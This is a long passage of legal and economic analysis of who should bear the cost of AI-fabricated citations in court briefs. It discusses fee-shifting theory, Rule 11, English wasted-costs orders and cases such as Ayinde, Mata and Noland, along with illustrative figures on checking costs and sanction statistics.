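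Polinsky and Che's basic model also assumes that a lawsuit costs the same however much is at stake. Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, drop that assumption. A defendant who faces a larger payment spends more on his defense, which makes each suit more expensive and discourages some victims from suing. Raising the defendant's payment and lowering the victim's award may then leave society worse off. Choi and Sanchirico cite a study in which the median case worth over $500,000 took more than two and a half times as many lawyer hours as the median smaller case. For high-stakes suits against wealthy defendants before error-prone juries, they find that victims should receive at least as much as defendants pay.

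Large penalties can prolong disputes, which limits how far courts can rely on them for false citations. Looking up a case name usually settles whether the case exists, so a heavier penalty for a fabricated authority may not prolong the dispute much. But whether a real case supports a proposition is often arguable, and a lawyer who faces a large penalty on that point will contest it.

The form of the payment matters as well as its size. Kaplow (1993), in *Shifting Plaintiffs Fees Versus Increasing Damage Awards*, compares making defendants pay successful plaintiffs' legal fees with simply raising damages. Both encourage victims to sue and make wrongdoers pay more, but fee shifting is worth most to the plaintiffs with the highest legal costs. Suppose a wrong does $5,000 of harm to each victim, and suing costs nine victims in ten $1,000 and the tenth $20,000. If wrongdoers must pay the fees,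 every victim sues and wrongdoers pay an average of $7,900 per victim. Damages of about $8,780 without fees produce the same average payment, but the tenth victim does not sue, so the average legal cost per victim falls from $2,900 to $900.

Paying opponents a fixed sum for each false citation they find would encourage them to find errors cheaply. Repaying whatever they spent gives them much less reason to economize, unless the court examines the bill.

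### Shifting costs one way

In 1993, Keith Hylton defended a different remedy, one-way fee shifting in favor of plaintiffs. In *Fee Shifting and Predictability of Law*, Hylton (1995) summarizes his earlier result that this rule gives people better incentives to obey the law than the American or English rule, and also encourages settlement.

Fee shifting can encourage care by making more threats to sue credible. If each side's costs are $2,000, a $1,000 claim is never worth bringing under the American rule. It is worth bringing under the English rule if the chance of winning is above 80%, and under one-way shifting if the chance is above 67%. Under either shifting rule, a wrongdoer who loses must also pay both sides' lawyers. In Hylton's simulations, as Katz reports them, one-way shifting led to the most compliance and the least litigation. Litigation can fall as compliance rises because people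 who obey the law give others less to sue about. Compliance was similar under the American and English rules, although the English rule produced more litigation.

Applying this to false citations requires treating whoever complains of the error as the "plaintiff". In *Mata* that was Avianca, the defendant in the lawsuit, so a statute that awards fees to winning claimants would not have helped it.

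Katz points out that the result depends on the details of Hylton's model, especially the assumption that the plaintiff's actions don't affect the expected cost of accidents. That assumption is doubtful for court filings, because the opponent can look up the citations. In other models from the same period, which of the American and English rules ranked higher depended on factors such as whether precautions make accidents rarer or only less serious. Hugh Gravelle, who built one of these models, thought that correcting bad incentives for care by more direct means was more promising than using cost rules.

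### A laboratory test

Hylton wrote in 1993 that there was "not a shred of empirical evidence" on how cost rules affect compliance, and doubted there ever would be. Researchers can count lawsuits, but they can't easily observe how carefully people behave beforehand.

Massenot, Maraki and Thöni (2021), in *Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules*, avoided this problem by using a laboratory game. Students played doctors and patients for money. A doctor could pay for precautions that cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. The harm was worth 100 units of play money, and the precautions cost a random amount between 20 and 90 units. If harm occurred, the pair went to court, where each side chose how much to spend and the higher spender won. A careful doctor got a head start, and so did the patient of a careless one. The researchers ran the game under both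 the American and the English rule.

The English rule led both sides to spend more in court, and doctors took more care, as the researchers had predicted. The prospect of an expensive trial gave doctors a reason to avoid harm. In other sessions, pairs could settle before going to court. Those who failed to settle spent even more in court under the English rule, but the rule no longer affected care, and it did not change the settlement rate. *Legal compliance and litigation spending under the English and American rule* (2016), an earlier version of the same research, reports no difference in settlement rates for strong or weak cases.

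Most real disputes settle, so the sessions with settlement are the better guide, and they give little reason to expect the English rule to make people more careful. Where the rule did increase care, the increase depended on more wasteful trials. The game also differs importantly from a dispute over a brief because the patient always knew about the harm and whether the doctor had been careful, while an opponent who receives forty citations knows neither until someone checks them.

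### When both sides can take care

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can often do this by placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent accidents when prevention costs less than the loss. The test does not depend on moral fault, so it may place a loss on someone who did nothing wrong.

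Often both parties can help prevent harm. A driver can slow down, and a pedestrian can look before crossing. John Brown in 1973, and Shavell from 1980, worked out how different liability rules affect each of them. The analysis is simplest when only one party can prevent the harm. If only the victim can, a rule of no liability gives her the right incentive because she bears the whole loss, as Guerra and Parisi (2021) explain. If only the injurer can, making him pay for all the harm gives him the right incentive too.

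When both the injurer and the victim should take care, a rule of no liability gives the injurer no reason to do so, and a rule of full compensation gives the victim none. In theory, a negligence rule gives both a reason. The injurer takes reasonable care to avoid liability, and the victim, who then expects no compensation, takes care to avoid the loss.

The other solution is to make the injurer pay for all harm but allow the defense of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take reasonable care recovers nothing. The victim takes care to protect her claim, and the injurer takes care because he will otherwise have to pay. Most American states now use a milder version, which reduces the victim's compensation in proportion to her fault. Both solutions depend on courts demanding the right amount of care from each party.

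### Checking a brief: an illustrative example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An unchecked brief contains an error with probability 0.5, and an uncaught error does $12,000 of harm. The filer can check the brief for $750 and will catch an error 95% of the time. The opponent's check costs $1,500, because the opponent has to start from someone else's research, and catches an error 90% of the time. An automated tool can make a second check for $50 and catches half of the remaining errors.

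| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected harm left | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Filer | $750 | $300 | $1,050 |
| Opponent | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 |
| Both | $2,250 | $30 | $2,280 |
| Filer, then automated tool | $800 | $150 | $950 |

The filer is the least-cost avoider. Once the filer has checked, the opponent's check costs $1,500 and prevents only $270 of expected harm. If the two checkers tend to overlook the same errors, the second check prevents even less. The automated check is worth adding because it costs $50 and prevents $150 of harm, whoever runs it.

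Different figures would change the answer. If a surviving error did more than about $66,700 of harm, it would be worth having both sides check by hand. If fewer than about 6.6% of unchecked briefs contained an error, even the filer's check would cost more than it saved. The $12,000 figure for harm should leave out losses that the other side in the lawsuit gains, as often happens with a false citation, and include only losses such as wasted work and rulings that mislead people later.

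The theory of accidents predicts who will check under each liability rule. Suppose for now that every surviving error is eventually discovered, and that the opponent bears the $12,000 unless the filer has to pay it.

| Rule | Who checks | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filer never pays | Opponent | $2,100 |
| The filer pays for any surviving error | Filer | $1,050 |
| The filer pays only if it did not check | Filer | $1,050 |
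| The filer pays, unless the opponent failed to check by hand | Opponent | $2,100 |
| The filer pays, unless the opponent failed to run the automated tool | Filer, then opponent with the tool | $950 |

The last two rows are versions of contributory negligence. If the defense requires a check by hand, the opponent will spend $1,500 to protect its claim. That check removes most of the errors the filer might have to pay for, leaving the filer with an expected bill of $600. The filer's own $750 check would reduce this bill by only $570, so the filer stops checking. The defense therefore shifts the checking to the opponent, at twice the cost, although it was meant to make both sides careful.

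If the defense requires only the $50 tool, the filer still expects to pay $3,000 if it doesn't check, so it checks. The total is $950, the lowest in either table. The opponent's duty helps in this example only because it is so cheap to perform.

### When the filer will choose to check

Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, a party that loses a motion because of its opponent's false citation may never learn the cause. The filer pays only for errors that someone finds, so it may not check its citations even when it could avoid errors at the lowest cost.

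Suppose someone detects 30% of the errors left in a filer's briefs, and the filer pays a penalty S for each brief with a detected error. Checking removes an error with probability 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, so it saves the filer an expected 0.475 × 0.3 × S, or 0.1425 × S. This exceeds the $750 cost of the check only if S is above about $5,263. If the filer faces no penalty and has no concern for its reputation or its standing with the judge, it saves $750 by not checking and leaves others with an expected loss of $5,700.

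The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* would be slightly too small in this example, although bad publicity can hurt a lawyer more than the fine. The necessary penalty rises from about $1,750 if others find 90% of errors to about $15,800 if they find 10%. Checking whether a case supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the case exists, so opponents probably detect misdescribed cases less often than invented ones. If so, the same penalty will do less to prevent misdescriptions.

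Making the filer repay only the opponent's $1,500 checking cost would not give the filer enough financial reason to check here. Even if someone detected every error, checking would save the filer an expected $712.50, less than the $750 it costs. Repayment may still be fair to the opponent, but its effect on the filer's behavior depends on how the two checking costs compare.

An error that nobody notices can also help the filer. If it gains the filer $1,000 through a better settlement or a successful motion, the penalty has to exceed about $7,600 before the filer will check.

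The usual remedy for incomplete detection is to set the penalty above the harm, an idea Choi and Sanchirico trace to Jeremy Bentham and the economist Gary Becker. Dividing the $12,000 harm by the 30% chance of detection gives a penalty of $40,000. A much smaller penalty would get the filer in the example to check, but not a filer whose check costs more. A $3,000 check, for instance, is worth making because it prevents $5,700 of expected harm, but the filer will make it only if the penalty is above about $21,000. A lawyer facing a penalty of that size has good reason to contest it, and the opponent and the court would bear part of the cost of that dispute.

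## The view that the party who files an error should pay

Judges who deal with false citations generally hold the filer responsible for them. The filer decided to use an AI system, saved time by doing so, and signed the result. The filer can also check the document before anyone else has spent money on it, and often knows which passages came from a chatbot. The filer gains if an error goes unnoticed, and the opponent had no say in how the document was prepared.

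On this view, checking is a cost of using AI, and a filer who can leave it to others will take too little care. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

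People who agree that the filer should pay may still disagree about what it should pay for. Suppose an opponent spends $1,500 checking each of ten briefs and finds false citations in two. If those two filers repay the cost of checking their briefs, the opponent gets back $3,000 of the $15,000 it spent. The other eight filers did nothing wrong, so a rule based on fault leaves the opponent to pay the remaining $12,000.

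### How Rule 11 works

The main rule of this kind in American federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Lawyers who file a paper certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into both the facts and the law, so their factual claims need evidence or a good prospect of it. They certify this again whenever they later rely on the paper. A lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake and keeps arguing from it can therefore violate the rule even if the original inquiry was reasonable.

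What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much time the signer had and whether he had to rely on a client or another lawyer. Sincerity is no defense, and the committee that revised the rule in 1993 wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. Self-represented litigants must meet the same standard, although judges may allow for their lack of legal advice.

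An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the filer with a separate motion describing the violation. The filer then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and if it does, the opponent may not file the motion. A judge can also act alone by ordering the filer to explain itself, and the filer then has no right to avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper. But the judge can impose a monetary sanction this way only if the order came before the parties settled or the plaintiff dropped the claims.

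The choice of route also determines who can receive the money. If the judge acts alone, any monetary sanction goes to the court. If an opponent brings a motion, the judge may order payment of some or all of the opponent's expenses, but only if deterrence requires it. The 1993 committee explained that sanctions should normally be paid to the court because Rule 11 exists to deter rather than to compensate. It also said that an award should not cover work that an earlier challenge would have avoided.

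Suppose an opponent spends $1,500 finding three invented cases and another $1,000 preparing a motion. If the filer deletes the cases on the twentieth day, the opponent recovers none of the $2,500 under Rule 11. If the judge spots the cases first, the filer may pay a penalty, but the opponent still receives nothing. Judges can still award fees under other powers, including section 1927 and their inherent authority over misconduct.

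Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers from citing fake law. Individual fines in the cases he collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. He proposes ending the rule's 21-day protection for AI-fabricated law and giving judges more freedom to award compensation to opponents.

The second proposal addresses the problem in the example more directly than the first. Before 1993, parties sometimes hesitated to drop a doubtful argument because withdrawing it could look like an admission. If filers faced the same penalty whether or not they corrected an error, they would have less reason to correct it promptly. Courts could keep the protection against penalties and still make the filer repay what the opponent reasonably spent finding the error.

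### Wasted costs in England and the *Ayinde* case

English judges can make a wasted costs order, which requires a lawyer to personally pay costs that the lawyer's conduct has wasted. They can do so only if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, the conduct caused a party unnecessary costs, and the order is just in all the circumstances. The lawyer is entitled to respond first. Unlike a Rule 11 penalty, the money normally goes to the party who incurred the costs, and the lawyer has no 21-day period to correct the error and escape liability. But wasted costs orders apply only to legal representatives, while Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves.

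Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with serious kidney disease, asked the London Borough of Haringey for accommodation. The council decided he had no priority, but a county court quashed that decision in August 2024. When the council still did not house him, the Haringey Law Centre, a charity, brought a High Court claim on his behalf. Sarah Forey, a barrister who had not finished her training, wrote the grounds. She cited five cases that did not exist and claimed that a statute required the council to provide interim housing, when the statute only allowed the council to do so. One invented case had the citation number of a real decision about a charity's business rates.

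In October a deputy judge allowed the claim to proceed and ordered interim housing. Nobody questioned the citations until February 4, 2025, when a new lawyer at the council wrote that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later he wrote that they did not exist and threatened to seek wasted costs. The law centre had asked Forey for copies but never received them. On March 5, in a reply to the council that Forey had drafted, the law centre called the errors "cosmetic" and refused to explain them.

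Mr Justice Ritchie heard the council's application in the High Court in April, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey told him that she had copied the main fake case from her own list of authorities. He rejected this explanation because nobody could have photocopied and summarized a case that did not exist. He found that her conduct and the law centre's had been improper and unreasonable. He added that she would also have been negligent if she had used AI without checking the result, but he did not find that she had used it.

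The council asked for £5,147. Ritchie allowed £4,000 and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay half each. The council had broken so many court orders that he had barred it from defending the main claim, and he had already ordered it to pay £13,500 toward Ayinde's legal costs. He cut that sum to £6,500, partly because he thought the council should not pay in full for a document containing fake cases. Together, the £4,000 order and the cut left Ayinde's side £11,000 worse off, more than twice what the council had claimed for its work. The council still owed a net £2,500 because Ayinde had won.

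Ritchie also referred the matter to a court that supervises lawyers' conduct, which heard it alongside a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. A solicitor in the bank case had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the case.

Forey told the supervising judges that she had not knowingly used AI, though she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognizing them. The High Court concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision, but they referred her to her regulator. They also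 referred the law centre's head and the solicitor in the bank case to theirs. They warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough in future.

### Lopsided losses and disputes about sanctions

Lucian Bebchuk and Howard Chang (1996) give a further, economic argument for making fault matter in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*. Because plaintiffs cannot be certain who will win, both the American and the English rule leave some weak claims worth bringing when legal costs are small relative to the award, and discourage some strong claims when costs are large. They therefore proposed that cost shifting should depend on how clearly a side won, as well as on which side won. Plaintiffs with weak cases are more likely to lose badly, so charges for lopsided losses would fall mostly on them.

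Suppose the award is $100,000 and each side spends $20,000. One plaintiff has a weak claim, with a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing badly. Another has a closer claim, with a 40% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing badly. The table shows what each expects to gain by suing.

| Rule | Weak claim | Closer claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| English | $2,000 | $16,000 |
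| Plaintiff pays both sides' costs only after a lopsided loss | −$2,000 | $19,000 |

Only the last rule stops the weak claim, and it costs the plaintiff with the closer claim very little. It discourages the weak plaintiff more than the English rule does because she doesn't recover her own costs even if she wins. The result depends on judges recognizing hopeless cases. If the weak plaintiff's chance of losing badly were below 50%, she would sue under this rule too.

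Bebchuk and Chang discussed what their analysis implied for Rule 11. The analysis fits fabricated authorities better than misdescribed cases, because whether a case was misdescribed is more open to argument. Their model also concerns the decision to sue rather than the care a filer takes over a brief.

The main objection to any fault-based rule is that the parties will fight about fault. The committee that strengthened Rule 11 in 1983 already worried about "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes over sanctions. The rule it wrote required judges to impose a sanction for every violation. According to a survey report by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the next revision made sanctions optional, created the 21-day protection and made deterrence the sole purpose of sanctions. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also let a judge award the costs of a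 sanctions motion to the side that wins it, which discourages weak motions.

AI errors still produce such disputes. In *Ayinde*, the council recovered £4,000, more than half of it for its barrister's fee for a hearing that also dealt with other matters. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) reports that in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the US Fifth Circuit overturned a fee sanction against a trial lawyer in January 2026. In February, the court fined counsel $2,500 for a reply brief containing 16 fabricated quotations, filed in the same appeal.

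A fixed fine per error gives the parties less to dispute. In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $500 for each of two fabricated citations and $1,000 for a fabricated quotation. Another Oregon lawyer would have owed at least $16,500 under that formula in March 2026, but the court reduced the fine to $10,000, partly because he had adopted new checking procedures. Such reductions reward better practice but make the fines somewhat less predictable. The fines go to the court, as in *Mata*, so they do not reward opponents for finding errors.

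### What courts ordered filers to pay in 2026

The largest awards to opponents cover much more than the time needed to look up citations. The table combines figures from Vaquill and the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

| Case | Penalty to the court | Payment to the opponent | What the payment covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon | $15,500 | $94,704 | Fees and costs of the summary judgment briefing |
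| *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit | $30,000 | Over $30,000 in fees, plus double costs | The whole appeal |
| *Heimkes*, Alabama | None reported | Over $55,000 | Time spent dealing with the fabrications |
| *Rivera*, Alabama | None reported | Over $47,000 | The defendants' legal fees |

In *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. They then deleted the cases and quotations but kept the legal claims that had rested on them, which the judge called a "coverup". ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reported about $109,700 in sanctions and costs in Oregon, but attributed the figure to one lawyer in one passage and to several cases in another. Vaquill, working from the court's orders, put *Couvrette* alone at $110,204.

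In *Whiting*, the court fined two lawyers $15,000 each, for a total of $30,000. It did not decide whether they had used AI, and they had made matters worse by refusing to answer its questions. A court in New York awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay the other side's costs of up to $10,000. But opponents cannot count on being paid. In *Noland*, a California court refused fees to an opponent that had not reported the false citations.

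The court can also save public money by withholding a lawyer's fee. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed defense lawyer used an AI research tool to draft his briefs. Every case he cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated two decisions. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, although it accepted that he had been candid.

Most sanctions are far smaller than those in the table. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median of these amounts, which include fees as well as fines, was $3,000.

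Courts elsewhere use costs in similar ways. *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI* (Neilson, 2026) describes an Australian court's order that a migration lawyer personally pay $9,600 in costs. He admitted citing 11 invented authorities only after the court asked about them. The order also reflected his other conduct, including missing two hearings, so the amount was not for the false citations alone. In August 2026, the president of Ireland's High Court issued a practice direction, a set of instructions for people using the court, which warned lawyers and litigants about AI, with costs among the possible sanctions. It took effect the following month (*Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations*, The Irish Times, 2026).

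### Whether sanctions deter errors

Vaquill counted 4 American decisions about hallucinated material from lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October 10. Some judges take the continuing cases as proof that small penalties do not work. In *Whiting*, the court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", and a federal judge in Alabama gave a similar reason in 2025 for disqualifying three lawyers instead of fining them.

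The count alone is not enough to judge how carefully lawyers check, because it also rises when more filings contain AI-written text or when courts record more of the errors. The number of decisions rose from 14 to 207, almost fifteenfold. If AI-assisted filings had grown fivefold and courts had become three times as likely to record an error, the number would have risen about that much with no change in how carefully lawyers checked.

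Both kinds of growth probably occurred. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one work purpose. Opponents and judges now know to look for fake cases, and they have better tools for finding them, including an automated reference checker that Charlotin based on his database. For the same reason, the fall in his worldwide quarterly counts during 2026 does not prove that sanctions have started to work.

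To measure deterrence, researchers could check every citation and quotation in a random sample of briefs every few months. The resulting error rate would not depend on whether anyone had noticed the errors. They could then compare error rates in Oregon and similar states before and after Oregon's courts began charging per citation. They could also follow lawyers whom courts had fined and those whom courts had only warned, but a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead because judges impose heavier sanctions for worse conduct.

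The evidence on repeat errors is thin. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found five who appeared more than once. One appeared four times within 30 days, probably too quickly for a sanction in the first case to have influenced the others. Sanctions more clearly failed to deter the lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell*, whom a Colorado court sanctioned in July 2025 and again in May 2026 for another false citation. Sanctions can also fail to deter other lawyers because they never hear about them. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, and suspects that many lawyers never read about earlier cases.

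Typical sanctions also seem too small, in theory, to make filers check. In the earlier example, a filer could check a brief for $750, and others detected 30% of the errors that remained. If every detected error cost the filer the median $3,000, checking would save it an expected $427.50. If only 27% of detected errors led to a payment, as in Vaquill's data on lawyers, checking would save about $115. These figures leave out suspensions and bad publicity, and a few very large awards raise the average above the median. Even so, most lawyers who check their citations probably do so for reasons other than the expected fine.

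The largest awards have grown, but the share of cases that end in a monetary sanction may have fallen. Langham (2026) counted monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 and 58 of 668 in 2026 by late July. The totals include cases with self-represented litigants, and some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions.

### Dividing the bill among lawyers

Several lawyers often share responsibility for a false citation. One drafts the brief, another signs it, and a third may file it as local counsel, because many American courts require out-of-state lawyers to work with a local lawyer. Under Rule 11, a person who signs or files a paper cannot delegate responsibility for it. A law firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

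Judges have divided the bill in several ways:

- In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a special master, an outside lawyer appointed to handle part of the case, made two firms liable for $31,100. Each firm was liable for the full amount if the other did not pay. Most of the money paid for the special master's own time.
- In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who used AI paid $3,000, and two who signed without reading the result paid $1,000 each.
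- In *Couvrette*, local counsel had to pay 15% of the opponent's fees, a little over $14,000, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. The lead lawyer had to pay the rest.
- In a Chicago case from December 2025, a lawyer had to pay the opponent $10,000 and the firm $49,500.
- In a Delaware case, a judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. Local counsel had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

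Dividing a penalty can weaken its effect. In the same example, a single filer facing a $6,000 penalty saves an expected $855 by checking, more than the $750 cost. If two lawyers in separate firms each expect to pay half the penalty, each saves an expected $427.50 by checking, so neither has enough reason to check alone. They can solve this by agreeing in advance that one will check and both will share the cost. This is easier within a single firm, which can also require checks on everything its lawyers file. That supports making firms liable along with the individual lawyer.

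The problem with holding each lawyer fully responsible is that several people may pay to check the same citations. Assigning more of the responsibility to the person who drafted the brief reflects that person's knowledge of how AI was used, and a smaller share still gives the signers a reason to ask whether anyone has read the cases.

Rule 11 does not allow a judge to make a represented client pay for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments, but other sanctions can still harm the client. ComplexDiscovery reports that the court in *Couvrette* learned that the client herself may have helped generate the fake material. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently, so they would have lost the case even if she had played no part.

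## The view that the opponent should also check

An opponent has to read a brief to answer it, and some judges now expect the opponent to notice false citations while reading. On this view, the filer keeps the main duty to check and still pays for its errors, but the opponent has a smaller duty to check too. An opponent who neglects that duty may lose its claim to repayment, or at least draw criticism from the judge.

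### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

Sylvia Noland worked as a leasing agent for the owners of two Los Angeles properties and sued them in 2018 over unpaid wages and commissions. The judge ruled for the owners without a trial, and she appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and used other AI programs to check the results for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

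The California Court of Appeal, in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more. Most of the cited cases were real, so looking up their names would have exposed only a few of the errors. The brief quoted one real case at length on the rules for summary judgment, a subject the decision never mentions.

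The court could have struck the brief or dismissed the appeal, but it decided the appeal on the merits. It did so because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done, and because the owners had responded to the substance of her arguments. Noland lost the appeal, and the judges ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000. They said they had spent excessive time looking for false authorities and then researching the issues without his help.

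The owners asked for all their legal fees for the appeal. The court said such awards would be appropriate in some cases but refused one here. The owners' lawyers had not reported the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter. They had also not filed a declaration stating their fees.

Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) treats the refusal as a warning that checking an opponent's brief is "financial self-defense", but does not mention the missing declaration. LawNext reported that the court refused costs as well as fees, but the owners did receive their ordinary appeal costs, which do not normally cover lawyers' time. *Noland* is weaker authority for a duty to check than much of the commentary suggests, because the missing declaration might have been enough to defeat the request.

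### Criticism without sanctions

Judges have criticized opponents for not checking the other side's AI-generated material, but almost entirely in remarks outside the holding, which is the part of a decision that settles the dispute and can bind later courts. These remarks aren't binding, though lawyers who expect to appear before the same judge again have good reason to heed them.

An early example is *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, which predates *Noland* by two months. A federal judge in Texas wrote that the city could have pointed out the other side's fictitious citations. She did not think the city's failure to do so deserved a sanction, but she expected all parties to report such errors, because otherwise a court might reach an outcome "unsupported by law".

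Eugene Volokh, a law professor, quotes that order alongside two later ones in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, the opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge discovered only after the hearing that some of them did not exist. She wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations. But she ruled that his conduct was not sanctionable, because he had not cited any fake cases himself. That ruling is the closest *Nuvola* comes to a holding about opponents. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal judge in Mississippi quoted *Elizondo* and told all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse from then on.

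Federal appeals judges have made similar comments. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit said that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch an appellant's false citations "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" (quoted in Barago 2026, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*). In June 2026 the same court dealt with a brief in which about half the cases either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed (UIC Law Library, *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*), but they fined only the filer.

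The bluntest criticism of an opponent for not checking came in *Landberg v. City of New York*. Judith Landberg tripped on a loose sidewalk brick and sued the city and the neighboring landowner. While preparing for her appeal, the judges found three apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief and ten others that seemed to misrepresent the law. At the hearing in May 2026, described in 404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist*, the landowner's lawyer said he had not noticed that a legal principle in the brief was wrong. One judge told him that it was "your responsibility also to alert the court". The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but had concentrated on a different issue, the one that mattered to the city.

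A month later the court ordered Landberg's lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the court criticized both opposing lawyers in its written decision for not reporting the errors but sanctioned neither.

One opponent did lose more than a judge's good opinion. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute between former partners, Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz, over shared custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing they were fake, then cited them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. An appeals court agreed in March 2026 that the judge should not have relied on fake cases, but held that Torres had forfeited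 the complaint. That holding depended largely on what Torres's own lawyer had submitted to the court, so it is little guide to how courts would treat a lawyer who merely fails to spot an error in someone else's brief.

Professional rules require lawyers to report serious misconduct they know about, but the UIC Law Library notes that they have no duty to investigate every filing by the other side. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. Rule 11, after all, covers the people who present a paper to the court.

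### Opponents who found the errors

Courts have been more willing to reward opponents who check than to punish those who don't. Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) explained one such award for the Oregon Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Honl*. Six of the nine cases cited in the appellant's opening brief either lacked the quotations attributed to them or did not support the stated points. After the opponent's answering brief pointed out these errors, the appellant's lawyer asked to file a corrected version but did not tell the court that AI had caused the errors. The corrected version also had problems. The court struck the original brief, allowed a new one, and ordered the appellant's lawyers to pay the opponent $8,044.25.

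That sum covered about 23 hours of work by the opponent's lawyer and her assistant. Most of that time went into drafting the answering brief, which was now useless because the opponent would have to respond to a rewritten brief. About three and a half hours went into responding to the attempted correction and to the court's order to explain. The lawyer said that searching for nonexistent quotations and rereading the cited cases had increased the bill. Although the award is carefully documented, the opinion gives no separate figure for this checking.

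An opponent reported the errors in every case in the table except *Noland*. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, however, the defendant that asked for fees was not among those that had reported them.

| Case | What happened | What the opponent received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Noland*, California | The court found the errors | Ordinary appeal costs, no fees |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty*, New York | Two co-defendants reported them, and a third asked for fees later | No fees for the third defendant |
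| *Williams*, Oregon | The answering brief exposed them | $8,044.25 |
| *Montes*, Arizona | The defendant listed them and sought Rule 11 sanctions | Fees for finding the errors and seeking sanctions |
| *Support Community*, California | The plaintiff's lawyer told the filer | Fees for later work on the errors |
| *Flycatcher*, New York | A co-defendant asked for corrections, then told the judge | Permission to seek fees |
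| *Doiban*, Oregon | The opponent's brief pointed them out | Nothing; $10,000 went to the court |

*Jimenez-Fogarty* resembles *Noland*, but the reason for the refusal is easier to accept. Barago reports that the judge found no evidence that the third defendant's lawyers had spent any particular amount of time on the fake cases, so there was no proven checking cost to repay.

*Doiban* shows a limit on the reward. Lagesen explained that Oregon's appeals court had not considered awarding attorney fees in its earlier cases on fabricated law because the opponent either had not asked for them or had no lawyer. Under Oregon law, a self-represented party cannot recover attorney fees, even after spending days tracing false citations.

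### The case for a duty and its cost to the client

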